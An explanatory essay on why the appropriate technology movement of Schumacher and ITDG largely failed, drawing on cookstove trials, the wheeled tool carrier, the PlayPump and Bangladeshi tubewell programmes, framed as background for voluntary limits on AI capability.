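# Why the appropriate technology movement struggled, and what that predicts for voluntary limits on AI capability

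## What was the appropriate technology movement, and how much did it achieve?

The appropriate technology movement was an international effort, at its height in the 1970s and early 1980s, to develop and spread tools that were deliberately smaller, simpler and cheaper than the best that industry could supply. Its members worked mainly on behalf of poor people in Asia, Africa and Latin America, but most of their devices appear to have reached few of those people. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar request, to ship systems that are less capable than they could be. The movement has had half a century to produce results, so it is reasonable to ask why it went as it did and how far the same reasons apply to AI.

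Voluntary capability restraint means that a developer chooses to withhold, remove, cap or delay an AI capability it could ship, when no law requires it to. This choice matters most for frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Their rivals include the makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

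### Schumacher's case for the £100 workplace

The movement took its theory from E. F. Schumacher (1911–77), a German-born economist who worked for Britain's National Coal Board from 1950 to 1970. His book *Small is Beautiful* came out in 1973 and had sold more than 300,000 copies by March 1977, according to the Minnesota broadcaster MPR (1977).

In *Small is Beautiful*, Schumacher (1973) described nearly every poor country as divided in two. People in the modern sector, in the big cities, lived and worked much as Europeans did. The small towns and villages, which usually held eighty to ninety per cent of the population, had far too little work. Villagers drifted to the cities but found no jobs there either, while goods from city factories undercut the remaining village producers. Schumacher concluded that these countries first needed very large numbers of jobs, even if total output might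 sometimes be smaller at the start. He set four requirements. New workplaces had to be where people already lived, and cheap enough to create in large numbers without impossible levels of saving or imports. Methods had to be simple, to limit the demand for scarce skills in production, organisation and finance. Producers should work mainly with local materials for local customers.

He turned this into a choice of technology by comparing techniques on the cost of equipment per workplace. He used symbolic figures of £1 for the traditional tools of a poor country and £1,000 for modern industry, though he thought the real average for modern industry was nearer £2,000. He called the missing level between them intermediate technology and put it at £100 per workplace. It would be much more productive than the traditional tools and much cheaper than the modern plant.

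Schumacher argued against going straight to equipment costing £1,000 per workplace because workers in poor countries could not save enough to buy it. In rich countries, he estimated, the equipment for one workplace cost about as much as one worker earned in a year. A worker who saved one month's earnings every year could buy it after twelve years. If the equipment cost ten years' earnings, the same worker would need 120 years. A poor country might still get expensive machinery from abroad, but its people could not buy more of it out of their own savings. Schumacher also thought such machinery destroyed traditional jobs faster than it created modern ones, and that people who saw no prospect of ever owning it gave up even the work they had been doing. He had no figures for this discouragement, but thought anyone could observe it all over the world.

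Nicholas Kaldor, a Cambridge economist and wartime colleague of Schumacher's, called this sort of reasoning nonsense. Capital is scarce, he argued, so a poor country should put it where it yields the most output. He supposed that ten times the capital per worker might bring twenty times the output per worker. On those figures, £1,000 would produce ten units of output if spent on ten £100 workplaces, and twenty if spent on one modern workplace. The modern plant employs fewer people but leaves more to share out or invest, and the economy grows faster.

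Schumacher replied that such figures were based on machinery running at full capacity. He wrote that modern equipment on rural industrial estates stood idle most of the time because it lacked materials, transport, finance or customers. (If the £1,000 workplace in Kaldor's example runs for less than half the time, it loses its advantage.) He also denied the general law on which Kaldor's argument depended. Firms mechanise to raise output per worker, which can either raise or lower output per pound of capital. Finally, he rejected the premise that a country has a fixed stock of capital to share out. Unemployed men who have earth to move can begin by making wheelbarrows, turning unused labour into capital.

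Much of this dispute depends on facts that differ by industry, and Schumacher offered little evidence. He wrote that design studies and costings had shown intermediate products to be cheaper than those of the nearest city factory, but costings are forecasts, not the accounts of working firms. The wheelbarrow point seems stronger, though it depends on labour really being idle and weakens as wages rise.

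Another objection was that Schumacher wanted to withhold the best technology from poor countries and make them accept something inferior. By his own account, in his article *Intermediate Technology* (1975), critics in Delhi called him an imperialist and a racist for the idea. *Between the ‘Hand-Loom’ and the ‘Samson Stripper’* (Leonard, 2022) recounts that when he presented it at a development conference at Cambridge in 1964, Kaldor led the attack. Many of the Indian and African participants were also dismissive, because they wanted the most advanced technology available. In his book, Schumacher replied that the objection came from people who were not themselves in need, and that the truly poor had neither the best nor the second best. He may well have been right about the delegates, but his chapter contains no evidence of what poor people would choose if they were offered both kinds of technology.

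Schumacher borrowed heavily from an older, Indian version of the same idea. Gandhi had argued for decades that India's future lay in its villages, and that the poor needed "production by the masses" rather than mass production. Akubue, in *Appropriate Technology for Socioeconomic Development in Third World Countries* (2000), describes the spinning wheel as Gandhi's ideal device and mentions two bodies Gandhi founded to carry out the programme, the All India Spinners Association and the All India Village Industries Association. Gandhi still saw a place for heavy industry, and imagined electricity, shipbuilding and ironworks serving the village crafts. Schumacher discovered Gandhi's work in 1955, while advising the government of Burma, and in November 1962 he began a six-week stay in India as an adviser to its Planning Commission, visiting workshops and factories. He expressed Gandhi's preference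 in economic terms, as a cost per workplace. Leonard points out that in the same years, back in London, Schumacher was helping the Coal Board to mechanise its mines.

### What makes a technology appropriate?

The complaint about second-best goods also changed the movement's name. At a conference Schumacher's group held at Oxford in 1968, critics objected that "intermediate" suggested something inferior and covered only the engineering and economic side. "Appropriate" gradually replaced it, a word that was easier to accept but much harder to define.

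In *Macro-Policies for Appropriate Technology in Developing Countries* (1987), Frances Stewart, a development economist at Oxford, sorted the many definitions of appropriate technology into two kinds, one based on welfare economics and the other on a list of characteristics. Under the welfare definition, the appropriate technology is the one that maximises social welfare when labour, capital and other inputs are valued at shadow prices, which reflect their real scarcity to the society rather than what the market charges. Under the characteristics definition, a technology is more appropriate if it uses more labour per unit of output, less capital per worker, less skill and more local material, works on a smaller scale, and makes a simpler product for people on low incomes. Most groups in the movement used a list of this kind.

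The trouble with the list is that a technique can score well on it and still be worse at everything. Suppose a village can choose between two ways of making the same article:

| | Hand process | Machine process |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | £100 | £1,000 |
| Workers | 1 | 4 |
| Articles per day | 5 | 100 |
| Equipment per worker | £100 | £250 |
| Workers needed for 100 articles a day | 20 | 4 |
| Equipment needed for 100 articles a day | £2,000 | £1,000 |

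The hand process meets both criteria because it uses less capital per worker and more labour per article. Yet for the same output it takes five times the labour and twice the equipment, so a village that chose it would waste the capital it was trying to save. Stewart allows that such a technique might still be the right choice if, for example, it let poor people earn a living when they otherwise could not, but one cannot tell from the list whether it is. The list also leaves out slower effects. For example, a capital-intensive export industry may earn the foreign currency that pays for many more jobs later.

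The welfare definition avoids these problems but is nearly empty. Whatever is best counts as appropriate, which gives an engineer no direction on what to design. The definition also takes the government's aims as given, so if a government wants prestige projects, those are appropriate. Stewart kept the list because it gives direction, and added a separate test of efficiency.

Two cases from the period show why the extra test mattered. Indian researchers found that small biogas digesters, which make cooking gas from cattle dung, widened the gap between landowners and poor peasants in villages where landholding was close to feudal. Willoughby (1990), in *Technology Choice*, reports their conclusion that larger digesters owned jointly by groups of peasants would have done the poor more good. In sugar production, by contrast, small plants were appropriate for a time. Haustein, Maier and Robinson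 (1979), in *Appropriate Technology*, note that small plants made more than 20 per cent of India's sugar, with two and a half times less investment per ton than the large modern plants and nine times less per worker. Production costs differed by under 20 per cent. But a technology can stop being appropriate without itself changing. In Ghana, a similar small-scale technique looked like the better buy in 1969 but no longer did a few years later, after wages had risen and the large plants had improved.

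### The organisations

The first group was Schumacher's own, the Intermediate Technology Development Group (ITDG). He dated its founding to 1964 and said he started it with £100, his fee for a newspaper article. The organisation, now called Practical Action, dates the founding to 1965 in its timeline and to 1966 in *E.F. Schumacher’s founding philosophy and how it still guides us today*. The group began with about twenty volunteers.

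The group began with a catalogue, *Tools for Progress* (1967), which listed small-scale equipment that British firms still made, much of it for use by hand or with a draught animal. Firms paid for their entries, and the group was willing to sell Shell a full page for its pesticides. From 1968, panels of unpaid experts answered enquiries from abroad, first on building, then on water, and later on farm equipment, health and co-operatives. By Schumacher's account, the group had fifteen panels and thirty paid staff by the end of 1975. More than a thousand people were involved in some way, British colleges had taken on about two hundred student projects, and the group was working in about two dozen countries. In 2000 it had 300 staff and nearly a hundred projects.

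Some of the early work was ingenious. African cartmakers needed to bend metal round wooden wheels, and the cheapest modern machine for the job cost £700 and ran on electricity. ITDG found an old hand tool in a French village and had a college redesign it so that a blacksmith could make it for £7. The egg tray machine is a better test of Schumacher's theory. Zambia needed about a million trays a year. The smallest machine on the market cost £250,000 and made a million a month, so it would have stood idle for eleven months of the year. ITDG's machine had two per cent of the capacity at two per cent of the price, or roughly £5,000 for 240,000 trays a year. Four of them would have met nearly all of Zambia's need for £20,000. Output per pound at full capacity was the same for both machines, so the larger one lacked the advantage Kaldor described, and the smaller one suited Zambia better because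 the market was small.

Once a design worked, ITDG published it and moved on. Its water panel, for example, finished its work on underground rainwater tanks after testing them in Botswana and writing a handbook. Schumacher called ITDG a knowledge organisation rather than an aid organisation, and he believed that useful knowledge would spread by itself. Yet in the same article he said it was a very difficult question how knowledge from London would reach the two million villages that might need it. He had a journal and eight national groups in developing countries to help with this.

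Other bodies followed, most of them with government money. In the United States, ITDG's main partner was Volunteers in Technical Assistance (VITA). In December 1975 Congress added a section on appropriate technology to the foreign aid law. Its current version, in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, directs aid funds towards the field as far as practicable, including support for private efforts. The U.S. Agency for International Development set up and paid for Appropriate Technology International (ATI), a non-profit that supported projects such as oil processing in a Tanzanian village and wool spinning in Nepal. Germany had the German Appropriate Technology Exchange (GATE), and the Netherlands had TOOL. The World Bank, the World Health Organization, the International Labour Organization and several other international agencies opened appropriate technology departments (Fressoli and Arond, *Technology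 for Autonomy and Resistance*, 2015).

The American movement also had a domestic side with rather different aims. Greene (1978), in *An Introduction to AT*, traced it mainly to environmentalism and worry about the price of oil, and found its members working on solar heating, organic farming, windmills and pedal-powered household tools. They could buy standard products but preferred not to, or hoped others would come to share that preference. The federal government funded a National Center for Appropriate Technology under the Community Services Administration, its anti-poverty agency, and the Department of Energy ran a grants programme. California had a state Office of Appropriate Technology under Governor Jerry Brown, who admired Schumacher. Nearly all of this had appeared within two years. A directory funded by the National Science Foundation had some 200 American entries and 70 from abroad.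 Schumacher toured the country for six weeks in 1977, filled halls, and met President Carter. In an informal survey by Greene, nine out of ten people had never heard of appropriate technology.

### The results

Within ten years the mood had changed. Stewart wrote in 1987 that progress on any significant scale was "generally acknowledged to have been disappointing", despite many projects and some local successes. She argued that this was because the organisations worked on single projects, while farms, households and firms make most decisions about technology, in response to prices, credit and regulations that no project can alter. She observed that a typical annual report from an appropriate technology institution was a list of interventions.

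Polak (2010) gave the harsher and better-known verdict. In *The Death of Appropriate Technology I*, he declared that the movement had died about ten years earlier, and blamed "well-intentioned tinkerers" who designed things without asking what a poor customer could pay. As far as he knew, only a handful of the movement's tools had ever reached more than 10,000 people who needed them. By 2010, GATE and TOOL had closed and ATI had lost its funding from Congress.

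Stewart reported what people in the field generally agreed on, and Polak gave what he openly said was his impression. Neither verdict was based on a count, and Polak didn't list the tools that passed his mark or say how many had failed. Nobody seems to have had the means to make a count. It would need the number of each device that people acquired and the share still in use some years later, and an organisation that published drawings for any blacksmith to copy had no way of knowing either. Schumacher was more hopeful, writing that he had seen the rainwater tanks going up in another part of Africa and that the egg-tray machine had "a lusty sale", but he gave no number for either. Fressoli and Arond found that many centres in South America had closed and that some of their archives and libraries had disappeared, which in their view adds to the impression of failure and also makes it hard to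 check.

The movement's record also depends on how appropriate technology is defined. Polak counted tools that the movement had designed. The record looks much better if one instead counts every technology with the listed characteristics, because that includes India's small sugar plants, which produced a fifth of the country's sugar. It is unclear, though, whether the movement could take credit for them.

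The verdicts still deserve a good deal of weight, because the people who gave them had different stakes. ATI paid for Stewart's study, and she wanted more appropriate technology. Polak was promoting a rival method, design for the market, and his organisation IDE could point to a pump as evidence for it. They agreed about the outcome despite disagreeing about its cause. It would be surprising if dozens of designs had reached millions of users without Stewart, Polak or the donors hearing of it. Polak's figure of 10,000 is best taken as an informed guess at the order of magnitude.

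Practical Action, the movement's one large survivor, publishes figures on its results. According to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2024*, its projects improved the lives of six million people over its 2021–25 strategy, 13 million were within reach of its projects and wider partnerships, and another 33 million were affected by changes in policies and markets. Its income in the last of those years was £33.1 million. Only the six million figure is meant to capture measured improvement. "Reach" counts anyone the work touches, including through families, partners and changes in policy. The gap between the broad and narrow measures is wider in Practical Action's *Annual Report* for 2025–26, which lists 4.7 million people gaining access to "stronger, fairer systems" and 118,000 with a better income, a ratio of about forty to one.

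These are the charity's own figures, and many of them concern things Schumacher's panels never worked on, such as flood warnings by mobile phone or municipal contracts for sanitation workers in Bangladesh. Some of the work is closer to the original idea. Practical Action hosts a network of more than 250 local firms that sell solar lights, cookstoves and water filters in remote areas, but those firms mostly distribute other companies' products.

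## Why did people stop using the tools they were given?

Economists have measured how long people keep using improved cooking stoves, one of the movement's devices. There are also accounts of two other products, the wheeled tool carrier (a farm implement) and the PlayPump (a children's roundabout that pumped water). All three worked roughly as designed, at least at first, but many of the intended users still preferred what they already had.

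### The stove lottery in Orissa

About a third of the world's people cook with wood, dung, crop waste or coal, often on simple stoves that give off a lot of smoke. An improved stove burns the same fuel more cleanly, and many models have a chimney. *Up in Smoke* (Hanna, Duflo and Greenstone, 2016) followed one such stove for four years in Orissa, one of India's poorest states. The Appropriate Rural Technology Institute, an Indian group, designed the stove, which was made mostly of mud, enclosed the fire and held two pots. It cost about $12.50, in villages where each person consumed about $145 worth of goods a year. Gram Vikas, a well-regarded Indian charity, paid most of the cost, and households contributed mud, labour and about 75 cents.

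The study included 2,575 households in 44 villages. A public lottery in each village picked a third of the households to get stoves in 2006–07 and another third in 2009–10, while the rest waited until the end. Chance alone decided who got stoves first, so the researchers could attribute later differences between winners and those still waiting to the offer of a stove. Gram Vikas trained the winners. In each village it also paid someone who used the stove well to encourage the others and report breakages. The researchers thought the programme was better than most.

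The table compares winners with households still waiting. A "good stove" is any low-polluting stove in good condition. Families cooked about 14 meals a week. Carbon monoxide in the cook's breath shows how much smoke the cook has recently inhaled, and it averaged 7.1 parts per million in households without the offer.

| Year after construction | More likely to have the new stove (percentage points) | Extra meals a week on a good stove | Change in cook's exhaled carbon monoxide (parts per million) |
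|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 3.5 | −0.53 |
| 2 | 67 | 3.6 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 44 | 1.8 | +0.07 |
| 4 | 72 | 4.0 | +0.10 |

Carbon monoxide fell by 7.5 per cent in the first year. This is the only one of the four smoke figures that differs significantly from zero, and only by a lenient standard. Use rose in the fourth year because Gram Vikas came back to repair and rebuild broken stoves while building the second batch.

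The researchers found no improvement in lung function, coughs, blood pressure, birth weight or infant deaths. Of 30 health estimates, three passed the same lenient test, about as many as chance would produce, and all three pointed towards worse health. Families with the new stove burned as much wood and spent as long cooking as the others. They also repaired their stoves 2.4 more times a year.

Most winners kept their old stove and went on cooking on it. Use of the new stove varied more than the averages show, with some families cooking nearly everything on it and others never touching it. Among households that had not built or rebuilt a stove, the share who said they were not interested rose from 7 to about 26 per cent over the four years, and the share who had destroyed their new stove rose from 2 to 32 per cent, presumably to make room.

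### Why the laboratory results did not carry over

In the laboratory, the stove used less wood and gave off less smoke indoors than a traditional one. To get the same result at home, a family had to fill cracks in the mud, keep the chimney clear, set the pots squarely on the openings, and cover the second opening when only one pot was cooking. Otherwise smoke escaped into the kitchen.

The programme lost households at each of these steps. The offer raised the share of households with a new stove by 62 percentage points on average, but the share with one in good condition by only 36. About 40 per cent of people who owned a stove in good condition said they did not clean and use it properly. Taking the remaining 60 per cent of those 36 points suggests that the offer led only about one household in five to have a stove in good condition and use it properly, and this estimate relies on people's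 reports of their own behaviour.

Hanna and colleagues attribute the vanishing smoke benefit to broken stoves, falling use and careless use. Falling use can't fully explain it, because families cooked as many meals on good stoves in the second and fourth years as in the first. The rest may be due to careless use. It may also be due to chance, because the later estimates are too imprecise to rule out a benefit as large as the first year's.

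The RESPIRE trial in Guatemala came much closer to laboratory conditions. Fieldworkers visited every week to check that families were using the stove, and arranged free repairs. Carbon monoxide exposure fell by about 60 per cent for women and 50 per cent for children. But the Guatemalan stove cost $100 to $150, so some of the difference from Orissa may come from a better stove rather than the visits.

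### Other stoves, including some that people kept

India's government had already tried improved stoves on a far larger scale, subsidising and distributing 32 million of them during the 1980s and 1990s. Many lasted less than two years, and by 2000 only a small fraction of those built before 1990 still existed, according to Hanna and colleagues. There was no lottery and so no comparison group, but stoves that had fallen apart could no longer improve air quality.

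The Orissa result is also fairly typical of later experiments. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reviewed eight of them in *Biomass cookstoves to reduce indoor air pollution and fuel use* (2020). In five, the stoves made little or no difference. The seven trials other than Orissa went as follows.

| Country | Price to the household | Use of the new stove | Main results |
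|---|---|---|---|
| Senegal | Free | Main stove for 85% of households after one year, 49% after three and a half | Fuel use down 30%; fewer reported symptoms |
| Kenya | $0–30, set at random | 60% used nothing else after two months | Charcoal use down 39%; better reported health |
| Guatemala | Free, with weekly visits | 72% used nothing else | Smoke exposure down 50–60%; mixed health results |
| Uganda | $16, with a second stove free | A third of cooking time | Fuel use down 1.7% |
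| Malawi | Free, with free repairs | 0.5 times a day in year one, 0.3 in year two | No fall in child pneumonia |
| Mexico | Free | Main stove for 30% of households | No effect on health |
| Ghana | Own labour | Low | No effect on smoke exposure |

The Senegalese and Kenyan stoves were portable, had no chimney, and were designed to save fuel. They suited the way people already cooked, and the Kenyan ones burned the same charcoal in the same way as the stoves people already had. But the Ghanaian stove could not hold the large pots that many families used, and the Malawian ones had rechargeable batteries that often failed.

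The two successes need some qualification. Neither research team measured smoke exposure, and people's own reports of their health can mislead. In Ghana, people reported fewer symptoms even though they were breathing as much smoke as before. Some of the improvement in Senegal came from cooks moving outdoors. The Kenyan figures cover only two months, and the Orissa stove also looked better early on. The evidence that people wanted these stoves is better. Most of the Senegalese households kept using theirs until the end of its expected life. Six years after the free distribution, they were willing to pay an average of $11 for another, with two months' interest-free credit.

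### The wheeled tool carrier

A wheeled tool carrier is a frame on wheels, pulled by animals, to which a farmer can attach a plough, a cultivator or the body of a cart. Engineers hoped one shared frame would cost less than separate machines. *Animal Drawn Multi-Purpose Tool Carriers*, published in 1982 by researchers working on dryland farming, compares the device to a tractor with interchangeable implements. By then the carrier had existed for at least 25 years, but farmers had adopted it in only a few West African countries. The researchers still thought the latest results were promising.

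Paul Starkey's *Perfected yet Rejected* (1988) traces the history of the tool carrier through three decades of work, some fifty designs, and experience in more than thirty countries. Starkey found that people everywhere had called the tool carriers successful, but adoption by farmers was "extremely disappointing". In a notice of the book, the Technical Centre for Agricultural and Rural Cooperation (1988) called the machines "an engineering success, but a farming failure". Starkey blamed a lack of open discussion and too little farmer involvement in the research.

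The usual explanation is price. In a 2010 essay, Polak recalled a flight about twenty years earlier, when he sat next to a young engineer who was excited about a tool carrier he was designing for African farmers. The engineer had no idea what it would cost. Polak wrote that the project later failed, after spending millions of dollars, because the machine cost far more than small farmers could afford and relied on subsidies to reach them. He gave no price and no count of abandoned machines. If his dating is right, the conversation took place about two years after GATE, the movement's German body, published Starkey's book.

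A farmer who already owned a plough had little reason to pay a great deal for another machine that ploughed. *Animal-Drawn Wheeled Tool Carrier*, a publication by the machine's promoters, concedes that most farmers passed over the wheeled tool carrier because it did not save enough time, compared with ordinary single-purpose implements, to justify a heavy investment.

### The PlayPump

The PlayPump came after most of the movement's organisations had faded, but its backers promoted it as an appropriate technology. Children turned a roundabout, which pumped water from a borehole into a 2,500-litre tank on a seven-metre tower. The South African company behind it, Roundabout Outdoor, sold advertising on the tank and planned to pay for repairs with the proceeds. In 2006 American government agencies and private foundations committed $16.4 million towards a plan to install 4,000 pumps by 2010 and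 bring water to as many as ten million people, or 2,500 per pump.

Each PlayPump cost about $14,000 in 2007, up from $6,500 two years earlier, according to UNICEF's *An Evaluation of the PlayPump Water System as an Appropriate Technology* (2007). The World (2013) reported that this was almost four times the price of a traditional hand pump. Donors paid for the pumps, and villagers got their water free.

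The plan also required an implausible amount of play. *Troubled Water* (2010), a blog post from New York University's DRI, cites a newspaper commentary which calculated that children would have to play for 27 hours a day to supply 2,500 people. The makers' pumping rate of 1,400 litres an hour gives about the same answer if each person needs 15 litres a day. The real rate may have been lower. People in Mozambique told UNICEF that filling the tank took about four hours of continuous pumping, or roughly 625 litres an hour. At that rate, children would have to play for 60 hours a day.

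When children were at school or had tired of the game, women had to push the roundabout themselves. In FRONTLINE/World's *Interview with Clarissa Brocklehurst*, UNICEF's head of water and sanitation said that turning it alone was difficult and undignified for an adult. Some women in Mozambique did not mind the work but felt embarrassed doing it near a public road, where passers-by could not tell that they were pumping water. All the women UNICEF interviewed in Zambia disliked it, and adults in one community there paid children to play.

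Many of the pumps also replaced hand pumps that villagers had been using. At 63 per cent of the Zambian sites, users told UNICEF that nobody had properly consulted them or offered them a choice, and that they preferred the old pump. A quarter of the Zambian pumps needed repair, and three-quarters carried no advertisements. These percentages are all consistent with a sample of eight sites, so the sample was probably very small. But UNICEF also judged the PlayPump robust, with fewer breakdowns than common hand pumps, and about 60 per cent of the communities it visited in Mozambique said repair crews came promptly.

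Save the Children had installed dozens of PlayPumps in Mozambique, and its country director told *Troubled Water*, a follow-up by the American television programme FRONTLINE/World, that all of them were working in December 2007. By the time of the interview, only 13 were. Some pumps in the country stood broken for up to 17 months. In one village, the nearest working pump was 40 minutes' walk away, and the 150 families who made the trip were not welcome there. A Mozambican government report partly blamed Save the Children for not testing the sites properly. Trevor Field, the businessman behind the PlayPump, said he had warned the charity that its sites would never work. The villagers eventually got their hand pumps back.

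About 1,500 PlayPumps were still installed around 2010. Field maintained that most worked but conceded they were effective mainly at large schools. The device has survived there on a small scale. Roundabout Water Solutions, a South African organisation that carries on the work, reported installing 18 in 2018 at rural schools, most of which had lacked reliable water for months or years.

### Four explanations

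One explanation is that users did not care about the benefit the designers had in mind, which in Orissa was health. Hanna and colleagues asked stove owners why they would recommend the stove. Of those who would, only 5 per cent mentioned their own health and 1 per cent their children's. Many more mentioned smoke (63 per cent) or fuel (58 per cent), though the stove didn't save any fuel. When researchers in Bangladesh offered a chimney stove for $11, 2 per cent of people bought it, and halving the price did not help. Buyers there cared more about fuel costs and cooking time than about smoke. People did use the Senegalese and Kenyan stoves, which saved money and time.

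This explanation works less well for the PlayPump, since villagers valued water. In Orissa, families may simply have tried the stove and seen that it did little for them. In their 2012 working paper, Hanna and colleagues attributed the gap between laboratory and field results to households' "revealed low valuation of the stoves". In the published version, they were more cautious and acknowledged that the experiment cannot distinguish a poor stove from a good one that people undervalued.

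Upkeep may also have put people off. Families in Orissa spent about half an hour a year on extra repairs, on top of the more than three hours they already spent mending their stoves. That seems little time to spend on something they really wanted, but the new stoves needed more repairs than they got. The Malawian trial is a better test because repairs were free, and households still used the stoves less in the second year than in the first. Free repairs were evidently not enough to keep people using the stoves, although use might have fallen further without them. Upkeep mattered a great deal with the PlayPump, where the difficulty was getting repairs rather than doing them. Villagers had no means of fixing the pump, so they had to contact a company in South Africa and wait.

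Price explains why many people never bought an improved stove, but not why people neglected one that had cost them 75 cents or nothing. In an Indian trial, 8 per cent of people bought an improved stove at close to full price, and a rebate of a third raised this to 25 per cent. In Uganda, only 4 per cent bought a fuel-saving stove at $6 to $10, but many more did when they could try it free and pay weekly. In Kenya, a three-month loan raised what people would pay from $12 to $25. In Bangladesh, though, a discount did not persuade people to buy a stove they did not want. Price probably mattered most for the tool carrier, which was a large investment for a small farmer. Donors paid for the PlayPump, and could have bought several hand pumps for the same money.

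Finally, designers got little feedback from buyers because most users had not bought their tools. This did not itself make anyone stop using a stove, but it helps explain why poor designs lasted so long. A shopkeeper soon stops ordering stoves that customers return broken, while a charity may learn little by asking people whether they like a free one. In Orissa, 89 per cent of owners said they would recommend their stoves, perhaps partly out of politeness. The tool carrier received favourable reports for three decades although few people adopted it, and subsidies kept some of the work going.

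Save the Children received complaints almost as soon as it had installed PlayPumps, and UNICEF's report was circulating among major funders. But the villagers could not take their money elsewhere, and the fundraising continued.

### Poor design or limited capability?

Some of these failures could have been fixed without more advanced technology. The Ghanaian stove needed a larger opening. The PlayPump needed local mechanics and sites with many children and no working hand pump. The tool carrier could do everything its designers promised, but they had designed it for a farmer with more money.

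The chimney stoves are harder to classify, because they might not have done much for health even if everyone had used them well. Hanna and colleagues estimated that cooking every meal on a good stove would have cut children's carbon monoxide levels by about 18 per cent, a rough figure extrapolated from an effect too small to distinguish from zero. In Guatemala, exposure fell by half or more, but the trial did not show a clear reduction in pneumonia diagnosed by doctors. GiveWell's *Clean Cookstoves* (2019), a review by a charity evaluator, notes that air pollution stayed above healthy levels in several trials, and that a family with a clean stove still breathes its neighbours' smoke. The World Health Organization considers gas more likely to bring kitchens within its air-quality guidelines.

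The stoves seem to have been too limited for the health agencies' purpose, though a simple stove was good enough for saving fuel. The PlayPump was similar, since children playing on it could perhaps pump enough water for a large school but not for a village of 2,500.

People mostly went back to, or stayed with, something older and simpler, such as a mud stove, an ordinary plough or a hand pump. The PlayPump and the tool carrier were more elaborate and more expensive than the tools they were supposed to replace, so their failure is poor evidence that people reject products for being too simple. In Orissa, a quarter of households already owned a cleaner stove before the trial, usually electric or kerosene, but 93 per cent of all households did most of their cooking on the traditional one.

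## What did donors and governments reward?

Donors here are the government agencies, development banks, foundations and charities that buy technology for other people to use. They paid for most of the stoves and PlayPumps that villagers later neglected. Large aid agencies favoured big equipment with many imported parts over small tools, while small grants for appropriate technology sustained devices that few people would buy.

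### Choosing a well in East Pakistan

Bangladesh was East Pakistan until 1971. Farmers there left about three-quarters of their land fallow in the dry winter, when irrigation would have let them grow another crop. Much of the country had groundwater close enough to the surface to reach with a tubewell, a pipe sunk into a bored hole and fitted with a pump.

The cost of a motorised tubewell depended partly on whether labourers drilled the hole by hand or a contractor used a powered rig, and partly on the kind of engine. In *Economic Analysis of Tubewell Irrigation in Bangladesh*, Ahmed (1972) compared the combinations for one part of the country. Ahmed projected what farmers would earn from the crops they would grow with irrigation, subtracted what the same land earned without it, and calculated the annual rate of return on each kind of well. The returns ranged from 24.6 to 40.1 per cent. The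 drilling method and the type of engine made the most difference, and the low-cost wells generally had higher returns than the high-cost ones.

The low-cost wells also created more jobs for the money. Ahmed estimated that over twenty years one tubewell would provide the equivalent of 21 permanent unskilled jobs and one or two skilled ones. About 93 per cent of this work came from growing the extra crops, so drilling by hand can't have added many jobs at any one well. The low-cost wells seem to have created more jobs mainly because the same budget paid for more of them.

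These figures were forecasts, and they varied widely with their assumptions. The return was negative under Ahmed's least favourable assumptions and 95 per cent under the most favourable. Much depended on how fully farmers used each well, and *Economic, social and technical considerations determining investments in groundwater in Bangladesh* (Johnson, 1986) found that they used irrigation equipment far less than planners had predicted. *Technological and Institutional Alternatives in Asian Rice Irrigation* (Boyce, 1988) gives a likely reason. The average farm covered about two acres, split into half a dozen separate plots, so a deep tubewell able to water 80 acres needed more than a hundred farmers to cooperate. At one such well, the men in control refused to supply the diesel they had promised just as their neighbours' rice was flowering, and only timely rain saved the crop. Low use would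 have reduced the return on both cheap and expensive wells, so it was not a reason to prefer the expensive ones, though frequent breakdowns of the cheap wells might have been.

In *The Choice of Technology for Irrigation Tubewells in East Pakistan* (1975), John Woodward Thomas studied how officials made the choice. He too found that the cheap wells were the better investment, but that foreign donors preferred capital-intensive ways of building them. Drawing on Thomas, Stephen Biggs and Jon Griffith write in a chapter of Stewart's 1987 book that donors preferred such projects partly because they suited the donors' administrative and financial procedures. They add that the machines and experts came from the donors' own countries.

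After independence, the government and its donors turned from large canal schemes to smaller equipment, but nearly all of it had an engine. Until 1981 the government owned almost all the motorised pumps and rented them to farmers' co-operatives for a nominal charge. There was hardly any private market, so officials and donors decided which machines farmers could have. Donors had a great deal of influence because foreign aid paid for more than three-quarters of the development budget.

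Motorised irrigation grew from 850,000 acres in 1969–70 to 2.37 million in 1980–81. In 1969–70, farmers watered more land by hand, about 1.34 million acres, using swing baskets and the *dhone*, a pivoted canoe that lifts water a metre or two. Yet engineers did not measure how well these devices worked until around 1980, and official statistics lumped them together as "other irrigation". By 1980–81, the area irrigated by hand had fallen to 1.2 million acres. Some of the growth in motorised irrigation replaced hand irrigation, though Biggs and Griffith could not say how much.

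### The hand-pump project that nearly failed

One manual device, the hand-pumped tubewell, did attract donors. Bengali households had used it for drinking water since the nineteenth century. More than fifty local foundries cast the pumps, and three workers could sink a well in a day or less. Some farmers remembered irrigating with tubewells as early as 1966, and many more began after floods and famine in 1974. Officials noticed the practice in 1975, when reports reached the capital that people were stealing public drinking wells.

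A hand-pumped well cost $60 to $80 and watered about half an acre. Irrigating one acre of winter rice took around 160 days of pumping, so the well made little sense for a farmer who had to hire labour, but it could be worthwhile for a family with no other work in the dry season. Biggs and Griffith describe three programmes to sell these wells.

| Donor and start | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| UNICEF, 1975 | Sell through co-operatives, with preference for farmers owning under three acres | 10,000 on sale by the end of 1975; 43% of those sold used for irrigation; average buyer owned 3.9 acres |
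| U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID), 1976 | $14 million for 240,000 wells | Long delays; target cut to 160,000; 104,000 sold by February 1982; average buyer owned 4.3 acres |
| World Bank, 1981 | $18 million for 180,000 wells | Delayed by purchasing problems and a ban on importing pipe; extended to 1985 |

UNICEF could start quickly because it already supplied drinking-water pumps and only had to order more. Most of the wells not used for irrigation probably supplied drinking water at home, which was useful but was not the programme's purpose.

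USAID had more trouble. At first it could find no local agency willing to buy and distribute the materials. The obvious candidate, the Bangladesh Agricultural Development Corporation, was committed to motorised irrigation and did not take the job until 1978. In *Bangladesh Small-Scale Irrigation*, USAID's own 1983 evaluation, Tom Friedkin and colleagues called the effort an example of "a project which could not fail" but almost did. The pump was cheap, simple and already popular, but the planners had not settled its exact design or worked out how to import iron for the foundries, and the iron problem delayed the project for years.

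The worst problems were with credit. Planners set up a system of certificates to make sure the wells went to farmers with three acres or less, but it produced a lot of paperwork and did not work. Banks were reluctant to handle small loans, and farmers disliked putting up their land as security. Most of the benefit went to people with three to seven acres, which made them fairly large landowners in Bangladesh.

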